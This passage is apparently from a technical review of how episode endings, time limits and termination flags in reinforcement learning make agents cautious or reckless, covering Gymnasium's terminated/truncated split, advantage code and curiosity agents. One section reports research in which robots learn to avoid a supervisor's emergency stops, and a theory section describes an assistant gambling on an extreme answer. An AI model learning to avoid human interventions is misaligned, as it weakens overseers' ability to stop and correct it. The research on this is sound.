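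The repaired agent's 0.26 in GoToDoor is close to what an agent would score by opening doors at random, as the critique predicts. But Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of the method around a different learning algorithm, one that can't reuse old experience, and it learned slowly even in DoorKey, which has only one ending. Their implementation may therefore explain some of the shortfall. With three seeds, the gap between the last row and the always-negative reward in GoToDoor is too small to mean much.

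Jena and colleagues recommend the reward that can be positive or negative. Their proof assumes a perfect discriminator that gives +R for an expert move and −R for any other. An agent that loops one step from the goal then gets a return of −R + γR − γ²R + …, or about −R/2, which is always worse than the +R for finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues object to the same formula because the discriminator is far from balanced early in training, when almost every move the agent makes is penalized. All five grid worlds reward a quick finish, so this bias would do little harm there. The two teams' experiments do not contradict each other, and a task in which the agent has to survive for a long time would be a harder test for the formula.

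### Stops that nobody punished

The ending can also shape behaviour when a person triggers it. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study robots whose supervisor can press an emergency stop. The robot starts from a prior policy copied from demonstrations. In further training it gets a reward of −1 whenever the supervisor stops it and 0 otherwise, while two more terms in the objective keep its behaviour close to the prior policy. No people took part in the experiments. In most of them the supervisor was a program with access to an optimal policy, and it stopped the agent when an action was worse than the best one by more than a set margin.

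In an experiment with Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down gently, Pronovost and colleagues set the reward for a stop to 0, the same as for undisturbed flight. They still ended the episode at each stop and had the algorithm treat the ending as a termination. With no difference in reward, the policy should have stayed close to the prior policy. Instead it learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. A separate experiment suggests how a lander can avoid stops without succeeding. When the supervisor intervened only against fast descents near the ground, agents trained on stops alone stayed away from the ground, whereas agents also pulled towards the prior policy learned to land.

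Pronovost and colleagues attribute the collapse to the loss of the remaining rewards. A stopped agent can no longer collect the terms that keep it near the prior policy, and this loss outweighs everything else. This explanation requires those terms to have a positive sum. If they were zero, V and D would both be zero and the agent would lose nothing by being stopped. In the objective as the paper defines it, the terms combine into a penalty that is 0 for the prior policy and negative for any other, so an ending worth zero should, if anything, be attractive. The agent's avoidance of stops suggests that the sum, or the network's estimate of it, was positive in practice. The software automatically tunes the weight on one term, a bonus for random behaviour, which could produce a positive sum. The experiment is good evidence that a termination signal can teach avoidance without any penalty for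 being stopped, but it does not show that the effect occurs when every reward is exactly zero.

The repair is to record the stop as a time-out. If e is 1 at a stop and 0 otherwise, the learning target changes from −e to

−e + γV(next state).

Suppose the next state has an estimated value of 8, γ is 0.99 and a stop carries a penalty of 1. An ordinary step then has a target of 7.92. A stop has a target of −1 if it is treated as a termination and 6.92 if it is treated as a time-out, so a time-out lowers the target only by the penalty the designer chose. If that penalty is 0, a time-out has the same target as an ordinary step, and the agent has no reason to avoid stops. Pronovost and colleagues also give a theoretical reason not to mark stops as terminations, because doing so changes the rules by which one state leads to another, and their method assumes that those rules stay fixed during training.

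Recording a stop as a time-out corrects the value estimate, but the agent still misses the rest of the episode. In the main experiments on Lunar Lander, which give a penalty of −1 for each stop, the agent landed successfully 99% of the time when the supervisor was reliable. Success fell to 61% when the supervisor also stopped flights for no reason, often enough to interrupt about 99% of full-length flights. When the supervisor instead missed 99% of the stops it should have made, success fell only to 95%. Pronovost and colleagues attribute the difference to needless stops preventing the agent from seeing the later parts of the flight.

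### Setting the value of an ending low on purpose

Treating an ending as a time-out works only if the agent has some other signal that the ending was bad. In Kobayashi's robot trial, the reward did not depend on the motor current that ended an episode. The agent whose algorithm ignored the ending kept overloading the motors, and it also collected less experience because each failure cut the episode short.

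Kobayashi's alternative is to start from the ordinary target, r + γV(next state), and subtract an amount that is never negative:

target = r + γV′ − λκ × (size of two mismatches).

Here V and V′ are the network's estimates for the current and next states, λ is a setting that Kobayashi leaves at 0.5, and κ is a constant equal to about 0.25 at γ = 0.99. The first mismatch is the gap between V′ and V. The second is the gap between V and r/(1 − γ), which is what the agent would earn if it received its last reward forever. (The formula also multiplies some of the gaps by γ, depending on their sign.) If the agent has settled into a steady state, as when it holds a robot arm at its goal, both gaps are close to zero and the algorithm subtracts almost nothing, but a sudden failure produces large gaps.

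If a robot falls from a state worth 50 into one with an estimated value of 40, and its last reward is 1, the gaps are 10 and 50. The algorithm therefore subtracts about 7.5, which gives a target of 33.1. Treating the ending as worth zero would give a target of 1. If a designer uses negative rewards instead, the state might be worth −50, the next state −60 and the reward −1. The target is then −67.8, while the zero convention gives −1 and makes falling look better than carrying on. The subtraction makes a failure look somewhat worse than carrying on, whatever the sign of the rewards.

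On the simulated double pendulum with negative rewards, both algorithms averaged only 36 when the ending was worth zero. The deliberate underestimate raised their averages to 6,020 and 8,132. With positive rewards, it gave averages of 8,003 and 9,358, again higher than with an ending worth zero. On the real robot, only the underestimate produced the coordinated swing.

Kobayashi acknowledges that the method is a rule of thumb, and the extra exploration can reduce performance. In a task where an arm had to reach a target, with the rewards made negative, the underestimate did worse than the zero convention with one algorithm, scoring −11.4 against −8.6. The pull towards an ending worth zero helps when the ending is a success and hurts when it is a failure. Kobayashi's rule has no information about which has occurred, so it relies on steadiness as a clue.

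### Pessimism about what the data do not contain

Avoidance of endings can arise without a reward for survival and without the zero convention. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying actions itself. Most such algorithms are deliberately pessimistic: they assign low values to actions that the recordings do not cover, because the consequences are unknown. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this pessimism makes the algorithms surprisingly insensitive to the reward.

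In one study, researchers replaced the true rewards in standard data sets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several Hopper data sets, agents trained on these wrong rewards outscored the policies that had generated the data, and in a few cases they also beat agents trained on the true rewards. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards favoured staying upright.

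Li and colleagues explain the result with a small grid world that contains a key and some lava. The recordings stop when the explorer touches lava and otherwise run to the end, and an explorer that reaches the key stays there for good. The algorithm subtracts a penalty proportional to

1/√n(s,a)

from the reward, where n(s,a) is how often the recordings contain that action in that state, and it starts from a pessimistic estimate of every value. It therefore treats a recording that breaks off as if the worst followed. Whatever the rewards say, the best plan is to follow recordings that go on for a long time, and those are the ones that end at the key. All three wrong rewards led the agent there.

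In their theory, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the reward it has, subject to never leaving the situations that the data cover. Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the algorithm assumes a reward of −1 forever outside the data. At γ = 0.99, leaving the data is then worth −100. If the rewards in the data are all zero, staying is worth 0, so the algorithm expects to lose 100 by leaving. The frontier agent loses the same amount by dying when the ending is worth zero. Because the algorithm gives the unknown the lowest value that any rewards could produce, no choice of rewards can make leaving attractive.

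For the wrong-reward runs on Hopper and a two-legged walker, Li and colleagues removed the terminal steps from the data, so no learning target set the value after a fall to zero. The agents still avoided falling.

The effect depends on how the recordings were made. In most of the Hopper and walker data sets, longer episodes also score higher, because a fall ends the recording. HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policies in the data. Agents trained on wrong rewards also did worse when the data mixed many different policies, since an agent can behave in many useless ways while staying within varied data. Li and colleagues warn that a data set can be biased against what its user wants. If most recordings in a warehouse end because someone switches off the recorder once the robot finishes its job, a pessimistic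 algorithm could learn to avoid finishing.

The 1/√n penalty is a visit-count curiosity reward with its sign reversed. A pessimistic agent stays alive because it treats anything outside the recordings as bad, whereas a curious agent seeks out what it has rarely seen.

### Rewards that stay and rewards that fade

Curiosity rewards are positive, like GAIL's −log(1 − D), so under an episodic return a curious agent has the same incentive to prolong its episode as the agent that circles between two states in the three-state example. That agent can collect the same reward on every lap, because the best discriminator's output doesn't change while the agent's behaviour stays the same, but a curiosity reward shrinks with each lap. Suppose the reward is 1/√n, where n is the visit count, the ending is worth zero, and the goal is new and gives a reward of 1. After 100 visits to each of the two states,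 a step in the loop gives 0.1. The loop is still worth about 8.4 at γ = 0.99, allowing for the further decline, so the agent keeps circling. It prefers to finish only when a step gives less than about 0.01, after roughly 10,000 visits to each state. Survival bias in a curious agent is therefore temporary, but it can persist after most of the novelty is gone, because the goal gives a reward once and the loop gives one at every step.

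The fixes used in imitation learning only partly carry over to curiosity. If a designer added an absorbing state and let the curiosity method compute its reward, the state would look the same after every death, so it would become one of the most familiar states and its reward would fall towards zero. The learned reward would then be close to the conventional reward of zero that it was meant to replace.

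Recording a death as a time-out would make the target use the estimated value of the state in which the agent died, as if the agent were still alive. For the frontier agent, D would be close to V, so the agent would accept almost any risk. With a non-episodic return, by contrast, D is the value of the starting state.

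## Experiments on time limits

Recording a death as a time-out makes dying look almost harmless to the agent. The opposite mistake, recording a time-out as a death, is easy to make because the standard simulated-robot tasks end an episode at a step limit, and learning code by default treats that as a true ending. Pardo and colleagues studied this mistake in small puzzles and simulated robots. Their agents had no curiosity reward, so any change in how much risk they took came from the time limit.

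### A limit in the task or only in the training

The two targets that Pardo and colleagues recommend differ at the time-out: r alone if the limit belongs to the task, and r + γV(next state) if it exists only for training. A real deadline, such as covering as much ground as possible in 300 steps, also makes the value of a state depend on n, the number of steps left. Pardo and colleagues therefore give the agent n as an extra input, and the target at every step that does not end the episode becomes

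r + γV(next state, n − 1).

An agent that neither receives n nor bootstraps at time-outs gets contradictory targets for the same state. The target is r if time runs out there and r + γV(next state) otherwise, and the agent's estimate settles near an average of the two. Time-outs look like random deaths to such an agent, and how often they occur in a given state depends on its behaviour. If it stands still for a whole episode of T steps, the episode ends at that spot once in T steps, but if it always walks away from the spot, no episode ends there.

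### Jumping into a trap at the last moment

The simplest test, which Pardo and colleagues call the Last Moment problem, has two states. In state A, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. The agent can't leave state B, where every step gives a reward of -1. The episode ends after T steps, so the best plan is to stay in A until the last step, then jump.

Without discounting, jumping with one step left returns 1, with two steps left 0, and with three left −1. An agent that knows the time left can learn to wait and jump on the last step. An agent without a clock can't tell the last step from any other, so for T of 3 or more it does best never to jump. Knowing the deadline made the agent reckless, in the sense that it enters a trap it would otherwise avoid, while hiding the deadline made it timid.

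If the time limit existed only during training, the agent would be right not to jump. The trap would give a reward of −1 per step forever, which is worth −100 at γ = 0.99, so the jump would be worth 1 − 99 = −98. An algorithm that bootstraps at the time-out would learn this even if no episode contained more than T steps in the trap.

### Overtaking in a queue of cars

In Queue of Cars, the agent drives behind a slow line of cars and gets a reward of 1 for reaching an exit nine slots ahead. The safe action, staying in the queue, moves it forward with probability 0.5. The dangerous action, overtaking, moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1, which ends the episode.

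With unlimited time, a driver who always stays in the queue is certain to arrive, while one who always overtakes arrives about 35% of the time, or (8/9)⁹. With only nine steps, always overtaking succeeds 13% of the time and always staying succeeds 0.2% of the time. The best choice depends on the time left. One slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and staying with probability 0.5. With two steps left, staying first and overtaking only if that fails succeeds with probability 0.90, compared with 0.88 for overtaking at once. Two slots from the exit, the best choice is to overtake with three steps left and to stay with four.

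Pardo and colleagues trained agents with PPO. Agents that were given the time left learned to use it, along with their position, to choose between the safe and dangerous actions. The deadline made them take risks only when the safe route was likely to be too slow. Agents without this information could learn only a fixed mix of the two actions for each position. The mix varied between random seeds and was never the best one, so hiding the limit made behavior inconsistent more than it made agents riskier or safer.

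A small gridworld shows where such confusion comes from. One corner gives a reward of 50 and the opposite corner gives 20, each move has a penalty of 1, standing still has none, and the episode lasts three steps. The agent with a clock goes to the nearest goal it can reach in time and otherwise stays put. The agent without a clock always heads for the nearest goal, even when it cannot get there in time. Value spreads outwards from the goals because the algorithm bootstraps from the next cell two times out of three. By Pardo and colleagues' formula, a cell next to the larger goal is worth 49, a cell two steps away is worth 31.3, and a cell four steps away, too far to reach the goal within an episode, is still worth 12.0. The wasted moves lose little reward here, but the same error would make an agent take a risk for a goal it has no time to reach.

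### The Hopper that dives and the Hopper that stands still

The one-legged Hopper earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for each time step it stays upright. In a task of 300 steps, the agent with a clock learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The agent would fall if the simulation continued, but the episode ends before the fall can reduce its reward, so the deadline again made the agent reckless.

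The agent without a clock did not learn to dive. When Pardo and colleagues removed discounting by setting γ to 1, its training became unstable, and it learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying upright. The missing clock was not the only cause of this caution. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of how the design of walking tasks affects training, tested different bonuses on a simulated two-legged walker. The walker tended to fall forward with no bonus, learned to walk with a bonus of 1, and balanced without taking a step with a bonus of 5.

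Across 19 simulated-robot tasks, the agents with a clock trained more reliably and often scored higher than those without one, which frequently kept pace at first and then stopped improving. Pardo and colleagues attribute the plateau to the agents' own progress, because once a robot learns not to fall, it reaches the time limit more often and so gets more of the contradictory targets.

### A million hops from short episodes

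The photo finish is a fault in a task without a real deadline. To train a Hopper that keeps going, Pardo and colleagues kept the short episodes but bootstrapped at each time-out, which stopped the limit from making the agent reckless or timid. They report that the trained Hopper hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. They give the length of the training episodes as 200 steps in their introduction and 300 in their account of the experiment, but either way the agent kept going for thousands of times longer than any training episode. Ordinary PPO did much worse, both with the same short episodes and with the default limit of 1,000 steps.

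A second robot task has no terminations. The agent uses a ball to push a cube to a target, earns a reward of 1, and then gets a new target. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped at time-outs reached far more targets than the ordinary agent, whose learned values included almost no reward after the first target.

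The benefit does not depend on PPO. *Learning to Locomote* repeated the comparison with TD3, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, and found clear gains, especially for robots that reach the limit often. Reusing experience adds a problem, because a stored time-out records where an earlier version of the agent was when time ran out. In a gridworld with a limit of 200 steps, Pardo and colleagues confirmed that a larger store of old experience badly slowed learning when the algorithm treated time-outs as endings, and that bootstrapping removed most of that effect.

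The accuracy of bootstrapping depends on the estimate it uses. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) evaluates robot policies from recorded episodes, some of which ran out of time. When a policy often recovers from its mistakes, bootstrapping at the time-out rightly credits an unfinished attempt with the success it might still have had. But the estimate can be too optimistic when a robot that was going to fail looks much like one that was about to succeed. Pardo and colleagues similarly warn that the method needs reliable predictions and therefore enough exploration, for instance from varied starting states. Pronovost and colleagues, who recorded a supervisor's stops as time-outs, also assume that the predictions are reliable.

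### Running past the limit

A newer method lets episodes run past the time limit instead of estimating the rewards that would follow it. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) first trains a policy to copy an expert, then trains the value network on the returns that policy collects. Bootstrapping from the value network would be useless at that stage because it has not learned anything yet. Stopping at the nominal limit would leave out later rewards and make states near the limit look worse than they are.

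They therefore extend the limit from T to

T + ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max)/ln γ,

rounded up, where r_max is the largest possible reward per step and τ is the error they will tolerate. The reward they still miss is at most r_max × γᵏ/(1 − γ) after k extra steps, and the formula finds the k at which this falls to τ. For a limit of 1,000 steps, rewards of up to 1, γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 1, the episode must run for 1,459 steps. Ignoring everything after step 1,000 could instead cost up to 100.

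Across 15 simulated-robot tasks, the extension cut the number of steps needed to reach a target score by 10.4%. Kernbach and colleagues report only this overall figure and do not measure falls or risk-taking, so the result supports the arithmetic about values but does not show whether the agents became more cautious. The method also requires an environment that can continue past its time limit, and it is wrong for a task with a real deadline.

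### Deadlines and risk in theory

The behaviour of the Hopper and the car does not depend on how the agents learned it. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) prove related results for an agent that already knows the probability of every outcome. The agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and the process stops if the budget reaches zero. If a loss is larger than the budget, the agent loses only what it has left.

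In one example, an assistant has one round left and a budget of 10 points of user satisfaction. A moderate answer gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. An extreme answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. Because the assistant can lose no more than 10, its average is 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extreme one, so it gives the extreme answer.

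Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that short horizons with small budgets favour such gambles, while long horizons favour safety, because an early stop then forfeits many future rewards. In their computed policies, the agent stops choosing the risky action at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. Making the worst outcome worse has no effect, since the agent's loss is already at its limit. A designer has to make the safe action more attractive instead. These results are proofs and numerical solutions, and the agents did not have to learn anything.

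### What time limits should do to curious agents

No experiment with curiosity rewards seems to have varied how the algorithm credits a time-out, so everything in this subsection before the experiments at its end is inference from the arithmetic.

An agent that dies near a known deadline loses little, since the episode is almost over, but it won't necessarily accept every gamble. In the frontier example, the agent earns 1 per step at the frontier and 1.5 per step in the room beyond the jump. As the deadline nears, the values of both places shrink by the same factor, so the highest acceptable risk stays at 0.33 when the return counts no reward after the episode ends. The deadline makes the agent bolder only if the reward for the gamble arrives quickly, as it does for the diving Hopper. Curiosity rewards often do, because much of a new room's novelty comes with the first look.

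Suppose a successful jump gives an immediate reward of 10 and the agent continues to receive 1 per step as before. The table shows how much return the agent loses by dying and the highest risk it accepts. When the return continues through the reset, the starting state has a value of 36.6, as in the example with a 100-step walk back.

| Steps left | Price of death, return stops | Highest risk | Price of death, return runs on | Highest risk |
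|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 0.09 | 63.4 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 0.14 | 40.2 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.51 | 6.1 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.6 | 0.94 |

A deadline has a similar effect whether the return stops at death or continues past it. If the return continues, the reset is coming anyway, and dying only brings it forward. If the return stops at death, a curious agent could still have reason to make a fatal leap at the last step. For example, if the leap shows it something worth 5 and staying alive earns 1 per step, it should never leap without a deadline, because staying is worth 100, but with a deadline it should stay until the last step and then leap. In both cases, the agent has to know the time. Few designers of curious agents supply a clock, but an agent can also use an on-screen timer, or count steps if its network has memory.

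A time-out that the agent cannot foresee, and that the code treats as death, lowers the value of wherever the agent tends to be at the limit. Suppose an episode lasts 300 steps, of which the agent spends the last 200 at the frontier. A time-out then strikes once in every 200 steps there, like an extra death risk of 0.005 per step, and the frontier's learned value falls from 100 to

1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995) = 66.9.

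The new room, where no episode has timed out, keeps its estimated value of 150, and the highest risk worth taking to reach it rises from 0.33 to 0.55. Once episodes start ending in the new room, it loses a third of its value too and falls to about 100. If the frontier's value has recovered by then, almost no risk is worth taking to leave it. Because the loss falls on whichever room the agent is in when episodes end, the agent is likely to behave inconsistently, with spells of boldness and timidity.

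The size of this effect depends on episode length. Pardo and colleagues give five minutes as the usual limit in Atari research, which is 4,500 steps when each action covers four frames. An agent that spends 4,400 of those steps at the frontier would value it at 97.8 instead of 100, a negligible error at this discount factor. But their observation about improving agents still applies. A curious agent that has learned to avoid death, or that waits in a safe corner, reaches the limit more often than a careless one.

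If the curiosity return continues through the time-out, the target uses the value of the starting state, and the agent learns that it will sometimes jump back to the start whatever it does. With the same 300-step episodes, the frontier is worth 76.1 and the start 27.9, so the value lost by dying falls from 63.4 to 48.3, because the agent will lose part of that value at the time-out anyway. The repair by Pardo and colleagues instead uses the value of the state where the clock ran out, so the agent never sees the jump. Code can also confuse the two values by accident, because the next stored value after a time-out belongs to the new episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a software library for computing learning targets, supplies the continuation value separately for this reason.

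The closest experiment with curiosity rewards varies the length of the episode. *DEIR* (2023) rewards an agent for observations unlike any it has met in the current episode, after adjusting for chance effects, and adds a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. It tests the agent in a chain of 30 rooms with limits of 300, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 steps. Performance held up from 500 to 2,000 steps but fell at 300 and 5,000. The paper suggests that at 300 steps the agent rarely reached the goal and pursued only curiosity rewards, and that at 5,000 too little novelty remained for the later steps.

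Nothing in the chain of rooms kills the agent, so these results concern exploration, not caution. However, *DEIR* could affect how the agent treats endings, because it subtracts a running average from the curiosity reward and, unlike *BYOL-Explore*, does not replace negative results with zero. Late in a long episode, when the remaining novelty is below average, each step can give a negative reward, and an ending worth zero would then look better to the agent than continuing.

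A time limit can also affect exploration before the agent has learned any values. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ran an untrained policy at random for 20,000 steps in two simulated-robot tasks and counted how often it reached the goal. The count varied substantially with the time limit. A long limit gives the agent more time to find the goal but can leave it stuck somewhere uninformative, while a short limit resets it sooner. An experiment that compares time limits in a curious agent would have to separate this effect from the change in how much future reward the agent could lose.

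### Answers that run out of length

Training language models by reinforcement learning involves the same choices. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each answer is an episode that ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length, and the reward typically comes only at the end, without discounting. One method it surveys, ThinkPrune, gives zero to any answer over the limit and tightens the limit each round, so the model learns to reason more briefly. Even when brevity is not the aim, a cut-off answer may contain nothing that an automatic checker can mark as correct. With a cap of 3,072 tokens (words or pieces of words), training in *PAEC* (2026) cut off about a tenth of the answers at first, and the share then fell rapidly. *DLER* (2025) found that tighter caps made rewards for the same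 question more variable, which destabilised a common training algorithm and lowered accuracy. Other designers tell the model about the limit, as Pardo and colleagues tell their agents the time left. LCPO states the length budget in the prompt, and *Magistral* (2025) uses a length penalty to signal that the cut-off is near. Cut-off answers can also be left out of the training update, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) justifies because a zero would punish correct steps made before the cut-off. This treats the limit as part of training only, but it discards the unfinished answer, whereas bootstrapping would estimate the reward still to come.

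## What benchmarks and research code do when an episode ends

Learning code can easily treat a time-out as a death, partly because OpenAI's Gym, a widely used environment library and the predecessor of Gymnasium, long reported both with one flag. After each action, Gym returned an observation, a reward, a flag named "done" and a dictionary of extra information. Programs used "done" both to decide when to reset and to compute learning targets.

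### From "done" to "terminated" and "truncated"

Gym used a dictionary entry named "TimeLimit.truncated" to record why an episode had ended, but many programs never read it. *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, by the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, reports that in July 2022 the developers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a popular algorithm that learns a value for each action). Only TensorFlow Agents handled time-outs correctly. Its environments return a discount factor instead of "done", so a termination can set the factor to 0 while a time-out leaves it unchanged.

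The Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* call most implementations of deep reinforcement learning incorrect for this reason. Version 0.25 included a fix but left it off by default, according to the Foundation's *v21 to v26 Migration Guide*. From version 0.26, the environment returns five items, including separate "terminated" and "truncated" flags, and Gymnasium kept this design.

The developers considered a "done" value that also gave the reason for the ending, but old programs would have kept running without using that information. They rejected having the environment return a discount factor partly for the same reason and partly because discounting belongs to the learning algorithm. Splitting the flag broke old programs, so their owners had to look at the problem.

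Whoever writes an environment still decides which flag to set, and the choice affects how much risk the agent takes. The Farama Foundation counts a robot stepping outside a boundary as a truncation, because the boundary is a physical restriction and not part of the task. An algorithm that bootstraps at truncations then gives the robot no reason to stay inside, unless the reward includes a penalty for leaving. Neither flag describes the third treatment, in which the return runs through the reset, so a programmer who wants that has to ignore both.

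### The flags in an advantage calculation

PPO, the algorithm in both 2018 curiosity studies, trains its policy on advantages. An action's advantage is how much better things went after it than the value estimate predicted. The code usually works backwards through a stretch of play:

```
for t from the last step to the first:
    error = reward[t] + gamma * (1 - terminated[t]) * next_value[t] - value[t]
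    advantage[t] = error + gamma * lambda * (1 - ended[t]) * advantage[t+1]
```

Here "ended" is 1 after a termination or a time-out, and lambda, between 0 and 1, sets how much of a later error reaches earlier actions. At a time-out, "next_value" has to be the value of the state the agent was in when the time limit was reached.

Suppose the agent dies at the frontier, where V is 100, on a step with a reward of 1. If the code uses the termination flag, the error is −99. If it hides the flag and the next value is 36.6, the value of a start state 100 steps away, the error is −62.8. If it records the death as a time-out and the last state's value is still 100, the error is 0. With lambda at 0.95, an action ten steps before the death receives about 54% of the error, which is −53.6, −34.0 or 0 in the three cases. Hiding the flag also passes errors from the new episode back to actions taken before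 the death.

*rl-triton* writes the second line of the loop as A = α + βA′, where A′ is the advantage at the next step, α is the error and β is zero after any ending. Seven common estimation methods share this form, so a graphics processor can combine 1,024 steps in about ten rounds instead of one step at a time. One row of data can hold several episodes, so the paper also defines what happens at episode boundaries and at the end of a row. A termination sets the next value to zero, a time-out uses a value that the caller supplies, and both set β to zero. If the row stops in mid-episode, the next state's value still counts. A programmer could therefore get a non-episodic curiosity return by passing zeros for both the termination and time-out flags, which treats each death as an ordinary step.

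### Lost lives as endings

Many programs for training Atari agents set the end-of-episode flag whenever the player loses a life, although the game continues from a nearby point. Machado and colleagues advised against this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. The agent receives an ending signal without a reset. Burda and colleagues did the opposite in their work on curiosity, resetting the game without signaling the ending to the agent.

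The flag can make an agent much more cautious. In the running example, where losing a life puts the player 20 steps behind the frontier, it lowers the highest acceptable risk from about 0.73 to 0.33. The flag doesn't affect a curiosity return that ignores it, but it does affect a novelty memory that the code clears when the flag is set, as in the runs where Stanton and Clune's agents leapt off ledges.

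*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduces a Sonic the Hedgehog benchmark built from 58 levels of three games. An episode ends when the player completes the level, loses a life or has played for 4,500 steps, about five minutes. The player then restarts the same level. An agent trained only on curiosity should therefore avoid finishing the level much as it avoids dying, since both return it to a familiar place. In Super Mario Bros., by contrast, finishing a level opened new ones.

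The benchmark's own reward creates a different mismatch, in which discounting can make an agent far more reckless than the scoring justifies. The agent earns reward in proportion to the distance it covers, up to 9,000 at the end of the level, plus a bonus that falls from 1,000 to zero over the 4,500 steps. Suppose an agent on course to finish in 2,250 steps is halfway through and can take a shortcut that saves 50 steps but may kill it. The shortcut adds about 11 points to the final score and death loses about 5,000, so it is worth a risk of up to only 0.2%. With γ = 0.99, which Nichol and colleagues used for their PPO agents, the rest of the level is worth only about 400 and the shortcut brings 200 points forward, so the agent should accept a risk of up to 33%.

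### Bonuses for staying upright

Simulated walking tasks such as Hopper give the agent a bonus for each step it stays upright and end the episode when it falls. An experimenter who trains a new algorithm on one of these tasks inherits both rules. If the ending has a value of zero, a bonus of 5 per step at γ = 0.99 adds as much as 500 to the loss from falling.

Suppose a robot can stand still safely and earn the bonus b, or walk, earn 1 more per step, and fall with probability δ at each step. Walking is worth more if

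(b + 1)/(1 − 0.99(1 − δ)) > 100b.

With b = 1, the robot should walk if it falls less than about once in 99 steps. With b = 5, it must fall less than about once in 495 steps, which a robot that is still learning will rarely manage. With no bonus, it should walk however often it falls. The walker in *Learning to Locomote* behaved this way at the same three bonuses. Training such a robot on curiosity alone removes the bonus but keeps the early ending, which still causes survival bias unless the algorithm ignores the flag that marks the episode's end.

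### Automatic resets

Training programs often run many copies of an environment at once, and the copies reach their endings at different times. The software therefore usually resets each copy without being asked. Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes three arrangements in Gymnasium:

- In same-step mode, the software resets the copy within the call that ended the episode. The returned observation is the first of the new episode, and the true last one sits in a separate entry named "final_obs".
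- In next-step mode, the default, the call returns the true last observation, and the following call performs the reset.
- In disabled mode, the training program requests each reset itself.

In same-step mode, the algorithm can wrongly use the start of the new episode as the next state instead of the last state of the old one. This doesn't affect the learning target at a termination, because the termination flag multiplies the next value by zero. At a time-out at the frontier, however, it lowers the target from 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 to 37.2. In the earlier example of 300-step episodes, the frontier's value falls to 76.1. If death is still worth zero and no episode has yet timed out in the new room, the highest acceptable risk rises from 0.33 to 0.49.

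For a non-episodic curiosity return, the same substitution is correct, because the target should use the first state of the new episode. Next-step mode makes this harder. It adds an entry at each ending, in which the last state of one episode leads to the first state of the next, and Towers advises programmers to leave such entries out of training. But for an agent that ignores endings, that entry is the only link between death and the restart. Without it, the algorithm has no data on what follows the last state, which was also the problem when Kobayashi's program ignored endings.

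The mode can also affect the curiosity reward for dying. Random network distillation rewards the agent for reaching an unfamiliar next observation. In same-step mode, unless the program fetches the last observation separately, that observation is the next episode's opening screen, not the screen on which the player died. The agent then gets no bonus for an unusual death screen, which removes one reason it might accept more risk.

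### What code for curious agents does with the flag

The code that Burda and colleagues released for their large-scale study trains an agent on Breakout by default, with curiosity as its only reward. *Dynamic Bottleneck*, which uses that code as a baseline, also hides episode endings from the algorithm unless the user turns on a setting called "use_news". Its main loop requests a reset only once, at the beginning, so the parallel environments must reset themselves after that. When an episode ends, the value at the next step is therefore the value of the restart.

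The setting applies to both deaths and time-outs, and the default limit is 4,500 steps. The Atari set-up doesn't add a rule that ends the episode when the agent loses a life, so the flag should mark only game over or a time-out.

*Dynamic Bottleneck* has one value estimate and adds the score and the curiosity reward together before computing advantages. The score has a weight of 0 by default, so ignoring the episode's end affects only curiosity. If a user gives the score a positive weight and leaves "use_news" off, the score's return also continues past the reset, and the agent can get trapped collecting the same coin and dying over and over. Turning "use_news" on removes this trap but also makes the curiosity return episodic.

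Random network distillation, as Burda and colleagues describe it, avoids this choice because its two value estimates use different flags:

```
curiosity: ended = 0
score:     ended = 1 at game over, otherwise 0
```

Programmers who reimplement the method could lose this detail without noticing. CleanRL's *ppo rnd*, a widely used reimplementation, has a reported average score of 7,100 on Montezuma's Revenge from one run, against 8,152 from three runs of the original. Similar scores do not show that two programs treat endings alike, because the original scored about the same on average with either kind of curiosity return.

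The table compares each convention with a return that stops only at true terminations and bootstraps at time-outs.

| Convention | Where found | Push towards caution or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each lost life ends the episode | Many Atari programs; the Sonic benchmark of Nichol and colleagues | Caution |
| A time-out counts as a death | Programs that use Gym's "done" for both | Risk or caution, depending on where time runs out |
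| Bonus for each step upright, and a fall worth zero | Simulated walking tasks | Caution |
| First state of the new episode used after a time-out | Same-step resets, if the program ignores "final_obs" | Risk where episodes often time out |
| Curiosity return ignores endings | Burda and colleagues; default in *Dynamic Bottleneck* | Risk, most of all when the way back is short |
| Score return also ignores endings | *Dynamic Bottleneck*, if the user adds the score | Risk, and sometimes deliberate death |

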